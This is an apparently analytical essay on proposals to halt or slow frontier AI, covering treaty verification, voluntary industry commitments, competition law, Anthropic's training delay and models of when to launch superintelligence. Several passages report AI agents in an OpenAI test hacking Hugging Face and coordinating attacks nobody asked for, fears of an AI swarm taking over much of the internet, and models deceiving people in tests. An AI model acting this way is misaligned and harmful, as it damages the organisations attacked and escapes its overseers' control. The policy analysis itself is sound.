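Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Training usually makes chips exchange huge amounts of data, so slow cables between them would allow ordinary use but prevent large training runs. This distinction is becoming less reliable because in much of today's training, a model attempts a task many times and learns from its best attempts, and the attempts themselves look like ordinary use.

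Operators could also declare every job their chips perform, and inspectors could rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If an operator lied about 1 per cent of its jobs, rerunning 300 would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false declaration. But this works only if operators declare every job, and to check that they had, inspectors would need tamper-proof equipment or would have to stay on site.

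Little of that equipment is ready. In 2024 Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that secure monitoring features in the chips would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might take months. MIRI's team, which cites that estimate, saw no significant progress in the following year. In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify rules on large AI projects, including chip features, separate monitoring devices and interviews with staff. Many of the technologies involved had not yet been built or stress-tested. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. That would help against smuggling but would not show what the chip is computing. Until better equipment exists, the draft would keep inspectors in the data centres or have the chips switched off.

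Even perfect detection of training would miss dangerous uses of a permitted model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But AI systems now do part of the research at the leading companies, so under a treaty signed today, inspectors would probably have to monitor what people ask models to do. This is more intrusive than monitoring training, and MIRI's team considers it much harder.

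### Secrets and whistleblowers

Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that governments refuse inspections that reveal too much. An AI data centre may hold trade secrets, private messages and military plans. The draft would let inspectors read code and data only under supervision, require a log of what they looked at, and forbid them to take away storage devices. Military sites could rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreigners.

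Another clause undermines these protections by requiring the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Indian company would therefore be opening its files to both governments. Inspectors who reported only whether a site was obeying the rules would be easier to accept, as the limited missile sensors of the 1980s were. Engineers have proposed ways to limit reporting like this for AI, such as comparing coded summaries of a computing job instead of the data, but no government has used them in an arms agreement.

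*Treaty-Following AI* raises a related difficulty with agreements that also cover how governments use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Inspectors would have to monitor how each state deployed and directed its agents, and few intelligence services would welcome that.

Whistleblowers can reveal violations that satellites and meters miss. The draft would cancel secrecy contracts that stop people from reporting violations and offer asylum to informants and their families. Some countries already protect AI whistleblowers, and the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to them, but no international scheme exists. A small team of carefully chosen loyalists might never produce an informant, and even a large team may take a long time to produce one. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about fifteen years before Vladimir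 Pasechnik defected.

### The political demands

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on building superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed. The statement did not explain how to enforce the ban or who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

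By September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. The department would also have to work with the State Department towards international agreements on a ban. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

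Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would separately ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The list would need careful drafting, because existing models sometimes deceive people in tests, so a literal reading could cover products already on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Unless Congress passes the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

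World leaders discussed AI at the UN the same week. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

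None of this amounted to a ban. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls but wanted countries to halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. He also urged countries to bar from their markets any company that fails basic safety requirements. Countries without frontier developers could do this without waiting for the United States or China, although one small market would give them little leverage. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act before "another warning shot".

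Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, and Beatrice Walton argued a week before the UN meetings that these warnings demand urgent legal work (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, 2026). Governments have more than one way to make binding rules. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, but Congress approved the 1972 limits on missile launchers by ordinary majorities in both houses. The Security Council can also bind every country, as it did in 2004 when it ordered states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. That route is quicker than waiting for nearly 200 ratifications, but again any permanent member could block it.

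### Objection: a hidden project could break out

If smugglers had brought a million H100s into China and inspectors found 99 per cent of them, 10,000 would still be missing. If someone brought those together, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four months at the speed the draft assumes, enough to train many of today's frontier models. But such a site would need about 14 megawatts and a skilled staff, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of that size. They concede that registration may not be enough if a government sabotages its own search for chips.

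Breaking the agreement openly would be faster. A government that expelled inspectors from a registered site with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in 12 days. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend the time needed to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Either government seems unlikely to give its main rival that power over computers its economy depends on.

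### Objection: enforcement would need worldwide surveillance or war

Supporters of a ban say it would not require monitoring home computers, because frontier training needs large data centres (see, for example, *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*). MIRI's draft would not require clusters of up to 16 H100s to be registered. This is a good answer for now, but if algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

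Their solution is to stop the algorithms from improving, which means monitoring researchers. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such improvements. Governments would interview some of them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in certain organisations. This is far less surveillance than spyware on every computer, but it would be intense for the people affected, and an authoritarian government could use it against critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up in charge of it. That danger is real, but courts and legislatures would still have to limit the powers the treaty creates.

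The draft allows military attacks on data centres as a last resort. Attackers would have to explain their aims publicly, keep the damage proportionate and take no territory. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* accepts even war against a country that insists on building superintelligence, but expresses hope that clear warnings would make war unnecessary. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, though inspectors lost track of Iran's most sensitive uranium afterwards.

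The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right to self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor that Israel considered a future threat. Even a lawful threat of force would mainly deter weaker countries, because nobody could safely bomb data centres in the United States or China.

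### Objection: nobody can define the line

Superintelligence does not exist, so nobody can describe it precisely. Both the MIRI draft and the Sanders bill define it partly as AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction, but no inspector could test for that safely. Under the MIRI draft, anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count the operations used in training.

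The compute limit is clear, but it would stop many harmless projects and could miss a dangerous one that used little compute. The limits on research would be vaguer. A better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one, and officials would have to decide case by case how to classify each method.

*What exactly would an international AI treaty say* compares many proposed AI treaties to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which kept nuclear tests and waste out of Antarctica but did nothing to prevent nuclear war. Such agreements are much easier to define than a ban on superintelligence. They can also be steps toward one. MIRI's plan starts with declarations, secure communication and exchanges of information before any limits on training. However, AI would keep improving during the years spent on those early stages.

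### Objection: the great powers will not sign

In his speech to the UN, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so a ban on superintelligence would, in his terms, be a ban on AI. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Roll Call. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

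An article in the national security law publication Lawfare warns that a badly designed agreement could undermine the peace and security it was meant to protect. If the agreement slowed American AI while others cheated, for example, the United States would be worse off than with no agreement. This concern is a reason to insist on verification, but it applies less to a ban that inspectors could check.

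Scher and colleagues do not claim that the political will exists, but they think it would appear if leaders understood the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade them. That may be too optimistic, because leaders can accept that a risk is real and still fear a rival more. But the American and Chinese governments would have good reasons to negotiate. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, while a joint halt might last a couple of years even if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Once both had signed, they could press nearly every other country to join by offering chips to members and denying them to countries that stayed out.

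Some American politicians want a more modest deal. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi but did not endorse the Sanders bill. Casar says that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, but Trump opposes such an agreement for now.

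## Slowing down by voluntary commitment

Trump opposes an international agreement, but companies and governments can promise to slow AI development without one. A company can commit unilaterally, slowing down whatever its rivals do, or conditionally, slowing down only if they do too. A government can also broker a commitment by persuading several companies or another government to make the same promise without a binding treaty.

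Courts will rarely enforce voluntary commitments, so rivals and the public have to decide whether to believe them. Publicity helps a little, because breaking a well-known promise is embarrassing. Outside evaluators help more if they work inside the company and can see what its staff are doing. A promise is also more convincing if keeping it means losing money or market position, since a company that only wanted to look responsible would probably promise something less demanding.

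| Kind | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Anthropic's 2023 promise not to train models without adequate safeguards | The company can withdraw it |
| Conditional | OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to human-level AI, and help it instead | OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies |
| Brokered | A 2024 promise by sixteen companies, at a summit in Seoul, to set limits on risk and hold back any model that exceeded them | The companies choose their own limits |

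None of these promises has held anyone back much. Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026, partly because its competitors were carrying on. Several of the companies at Seoul missed the deadline for publishing their limits.

### The six-month letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded a new AI company, xAI, the same month. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that no laboratory paused, because none could be confident the others would follow.

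OpenAI came closest to complying, but apparently because it had no plans to train GPT-5 at the time, not out of restraint. That April, Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he also criticised the letter.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about research on the models themselves, but governments could have used those six months to start working out how to verify a slowdown. Three years later, AI companies' own employees were asking for that work.

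### Calls from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress so much that no one could control the results. They wanted the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. A later copy lists 1,386 names.

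The employees asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to start slowing down. This made the statement easier to sign and reflected their situation. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the tools for a slowdown without waiting for the US government. OpenAI said only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a response that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

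OpenAI had just paused its own model training, which Altman said it was forced to do because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a leading company can halt training at short notice when it has to. But OpenAI was responding to an accident, and it had not promised to do the same again.

In September, Amodei said two things had convinced him that companies must slow down. AI was contributing more and more to building its own successors, and the Hugging Face agents had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

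1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. The heads of other leading AI companies also endorsed slowing down that month, though endorsing it was much easier than doing it.

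OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later proposed more specifically that developers commit to common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of prediction error much like pretraining loss. They would not go below a certain perplexity until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that companies could cheat. For instance, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. Pachocki acknowledged that the limit would miss progress made after pretraining.

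### Why competition law gets in the way

In the United States, competition law could make it hard for companies to agree on a slowdown, even if they trusted each other. The Sherman Act, the main competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

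The risk depends on how companies organise the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions:

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
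| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Moderate |
| The companies promise each other to pause | High |
| A law requires them all to pause | Little or none |

Measures that make a pause trustworthy, such as duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating, also increase the antitrust risk because they are evidence that the companies have an agreement. Arguing that the pause is for safety might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Companies that lost could owe three times the damage they had caused, and individual states could sue them even if the federal government chose not to.

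No court has ruled on an AI pause, and Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient when the danger is a catastrophe. But a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against becoming the test case. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance, and they have opened a general inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Congress could remove most of the problem by passing a law that requires the pause. Companies may lawfully lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961.

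David Sacks was therefore only partly right when he replied to Amodei that worried companies could simply slow down. Each company is free to slow down by itself, and Anthropic soon did. But a company that does so alone loses ground to its rivals, and the law discourages companies from avoiding this by promising to slow down together.

### What Washington has brokered

On 29 September the White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. He evidently did not consider this sufficient, because in the same essay he asked for a law requiring every frontier company to admit such evaluators.

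Trump's administration also began to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit that month, and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could be valuable if an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. Kennedy and Khrushchev set up their direct line for much the same reason. But a hotline does not slow AI development, because it does not require either government to train smaller models or use fewer chips.

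### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on the frontier to other projects, including alignment.

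Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons. Moving the staff is probably better evidence of sincerity, because a company short of AI researchers that reassigns a hundred of them gives up the other work they would have done.

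Outsiders cannot easily tell what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody would probably expose a fake delay.

Embedded evaluators could settle that question by looking at the training schedule, but they would find it much harder to judge whether Anthropic is ready to resume. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects that auditors under commercial pressure would end up approving dangerous work.

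Amodei hopes that others will copy such measures, in what he calls a race to the top. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This may work for publishing risk reports or hiring evaluators, but delaying a flagship model is a far greater sacrifice for a rival. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that a company has to stay near the front to lead by example, so Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

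### How six weeks became two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, while computing power grows at a fixed rate. The forecasters can add a policy and see how much it delays each milestone. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so they try a wide range of values and report the median.

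Postponing the training run by 42 days delays Anthropic's progress by only about 6 per cent of that time, because its research continues. Its staff and existing models can use the time to find better methods, so the January run should produce a better model than a November run would have. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than modelled. If a rival develops the dangerous capabilities first, however, Anthropic's delay will not affect when they arrive.

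Anthropic also promised that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making AI more capable. This promise could matter more than the first. Amodei wants a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of both waits on the automation of work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

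| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A waiting period slows progress more than the pretraining delay because it applies again each time a company trains a better AI model. But researchers can still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse, so the total delay is less than the sum of the waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer absurdly small and supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for very dangerous AI. Six waits would add up to 84 days, more than twice the delay the model predicts.

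These figures are very uncertain. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a version of the model in which AI is slower to learn one kind of research judgement, which is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. That change moved the date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. Lifland's estimates for waiting periods also assume that companies wait after every small improvement, whereas Anthropic has promised to do so only for models that advance the frontier, and only as an experiment.

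Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would gain far less time than that. Lifland thinks reducing the danger that much would take many years of slowdown. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

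### Turning promises into law

Karpf, the critic of technological inevitability, objects that the AI industry should not police itself. Anthropic's delay illustrates the problem even if the company acted in good faith. Anthropic itself decided how long to wait and will decide whether it has done enough. Since November it has also had public shareholders. Amodei largely accepts this objection, because he wants testing to be compulsory and the government to be able to block dangerous models. He also wants states to remain free to pass laws stricter than federal ones.

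California state senator Josh Becker introduced such a bill on 8 December. From April 2027, it would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. It would cap the share of their computing power that they use for that research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research, though they could provide the model to customers in the meantime. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of the groups sponsoring it.

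The two limits complement each other. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap to slow research immediately and a waiting period to matter more over the long term. A law would also spare companies a legally risky agreement with each other. But the bill has only just been introduced, and a Californian law cannot slow laboratories in China.

### Amodei's global pause and China's answer

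In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he wrote that Anthropic and the American industry should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", but not pause alone. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that he thought such a pause was very unlikely, especially a long one, but said "we should try".

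Calling a pause infeasible is nearly the same as calling it very unlikely, so the main change is that he now considers a pause desirable. The condition he added partly explains this. In November he opposed a pause partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a pause that bound China would prevent that. But he had also cited AI's great benefits, which any pause would postpone. His December view is closer to what Anthropic said in June, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

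His refusal to stop alone makes sense if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds the technology quickly and 60 per cent if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then double the chance of disaster. But Felstead observes that every laboratory may think itself the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will stop.

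Amodei considers a partial slowdown more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies and hold China back with chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation. China might also slow itself a little because its leaders see AI as a political threat. Negotiation would add only modest measures, such as hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses. Most of this plan can proceed without an agreement because it does not need China's consent, but that also gives Beijing a reason to distrust his pause.

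*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Its reply to his December proposal was milder. On 8 December a journalist asked the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, she said that China had noted Amodei's remarks and supported discussion and practical cooperation on AI safety at the United Nations and in similar forums. She did not say whether China would join a pause. Trump rejects international control of AI, so the two governments do not even agree on where to discuss a pause.

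## What follows if a halt is impossible or temporary

People who think that nobody can stop AI draw three quite different conclusions. Each one needs a further assumption, which they often leave out.

| Conclusion | What it also assumes |
|---|---|
| Don't try to stop it | A halt that ends is worthless |
| Be first | The winner can control the technology, and the race doesn't make it much more dangerous |
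| Prepare for it | Defences can be ready in time |

### What a year of delay is worth

A rough calculation suggests that even a short delay could be worth a lot. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so if postponing superintelligence by a year lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average.

Delay also costs lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might have saved many of them. Even if it would have saved all of them from its first day, which is a very generous assumption, the delay would still save 20 million more lives than it cost. The result changes if the year lowers the risk by less:

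| Fall in extinction risk from a year's delay | Lives saved on average | Share of the year's deaths AI must prevent to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.8 million | 1.3% |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | 13% |
| 0.76 points | 62 million | All of them |
| 1 point | 82 million | More than all of them |

Delaying AI could also prolong poverty, but this matters less than one might expect. Roughly 800 million people live in extreme poverty by the World Bank's measure. If AI would have ended that poverty a year sooner, the delay adds 800 million person-years of hardship. By comparison, 82 million people with an average of 40 years left to live have a total of 3.3 billion years of life ahead of them.

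If we count future generations, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a year's delay. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, another 130 billion people would be born in the next thousand years. Including them, a year's delay would be worth 62 million deaths if it lowered the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. So the answer depends mostly on how much safer a year would make us and on whether people who don't exist yet count. Nobody knows how much safer a year would make us, and it might not make us safer at all.

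### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want somebody to launch a superintelligence, deliberately leaving future generations out of the analysis. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching now beats never launching when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true if *p* is below about 97 per cent.

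Few people want to wait for ever, so Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed share each year. A fall of 10 per cent, for example, takes a risk of 20 per cent down to 18. The best waiting times are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
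| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and research reduces it at a middling speed. If research is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for little benefit. In general, people should wait until the risk falls to

(*d* − *a*) / (*d* + *r*)

where *d* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *a* is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the speed at which research reduces the risk. With research that cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year (*r* = 0.105), Bostrom's numbers give a threshold of about 19 per cent.

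The table overstates how much life expectancy people lose in a short wait. Bostrom sets the death rate *d* at 2.5 per cent a year (1 in 40), because a constant risk of that size gives 40 more years of life on average. The real rate is only 0.76 per cent, or 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, and most people are young enough to survive a wait of several years. In the case where the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year adds about 28 years to each person's life expectancy by making the launch safer. Deaths during that year reduce life expectancy by about 28 years at Bostrom's rate, but by about 8 at the real rate. With real death rates, the best wait in this case is roughly ten years instead of eight months.

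Bostrom also tries more elaborate versions, in which researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or a little over a year before releasing it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a reasonable argument against using up a pause too early. But the plan works only if the developer can stop at the last moment, when the commercial and military rewards are closest, and if researchers can study the system safely before they know whether it is safe.

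Bostrom's critics mostly object to what he leaves out. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit adds that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years misses, such as the world's survival. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a whole, but considers it part of a more plausible view and worth working out separately. He also writes in the paper that its models do not by themselves support any policy.

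That defence is fair, but the results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. When another commenter reran it assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy to help future generations exist, the wait rose from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

### How a temporary halt can backfire

A pause may also delay AI progress by less time than the pause lasts. If developers stop training models while factories keep making chips and researchers keep publishing ideas, the unused chips and ideas pile up. Developers can use them all at once when the pause ends, and progress jumps. Researchers call this unused stock an overhang.

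In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) gives a way to estimate how much a pause delays AI development. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Its computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling that power doubles the speed of research. If the company stops for a year at the start, it resumes with four times as many chips and, by Gan's formulas, finishes in about 11 months instead of 18. The twelve-month pause therefore delays the finish by only about five months, and the company passes through the most dangerous stage faster. This catching up is one reason forecasters thought Anthropic's six-week postponement would gain only a few days.

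The same growth could make the restart safer. Gan points out that after a year's pause, the company could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for safety research. So the rules for ending a pause matter as much as its length. Governments could also limit chip production during the pause, and a long pause would reduce production anyway, because companies buy AI chips in the hope of selling better AI. Still, the Soviet Union's test of a record-breaking bomb soon after the nuclear test moratorium shows that the danger is real.

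**Careful developers may lose ground** if they stop and careless ones don't. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push the work into military laboratories, where outsiders see less of it. The usual answer is to make everyone stop together. Where that is impossible, a leading company can still pause and use its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. However, leads in AI are only a few months long.

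**The time may be wasted.** Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the monthly risk that a proposed limit allows. The company would need at least 17 months to get it under the limit, with every chip working on safety. It would have 30 months if development were allowed to finish a year late. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not meet the limit in time. If the research achieved nothing, going slowly could increase the danger, because people would be exposed to risky models for longer. But governments could also use the time to build inspection equipment or defences against misuse.

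Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. One commenter objected that many of them, such as cheating or work moving abroad, are ways a pause could fail rather than harms caused by a pause that worked. This is a good reply to those items, but it does not address the worry that a successful pause would become a permanent ban, or that officials would keep the powers they gained to enforce the pause.

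### Why being first may not help

If somebody will build superintelligence anyway, it seems better for careful people to build it first, but their joining the race could also make everybody hurry. Suppose again that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if a careful company wins and 40 per cent if a rival does. If the careful company joins the race and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 40 to about 33 per cent. But if the added haste raises each company's risk by more than 7 percentage points, the world would have been safer if the careful company had stayed out.

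Nobody knows how large this effect is, but it could be much larger than 7 points. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing companies with three that follow a common rule on research computing power. When the companies compete, development takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less.

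Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed that safety research works and that the danger ends once the final system is finished, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison is still useful because it separates two reasons for hurrying. Each company wants to win, and each bears only part of the harm its speed could cause. In most of Gan's calculations, the desire to win matters more.

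If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the common pace. In practice, companies keep some findings secret and publish others late, and foreign rivals would also read whatever was published.

Making AI safer does not necessarily remove the problem either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than are rational for humanity as a whole. If safety techniques make the gamble look acceptable to them sooner, they may launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

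### Building defences first

Preparing is the most sensible of the three conclusions, and it is compatible with trying to stop or slow AI. Bostrom's main version is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Even if people eventually invent everything, the order can matter a great deal. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that vaccines didn't have to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, far fewer people might have died when Europeans brought their diseases to the Americas.

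Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons.
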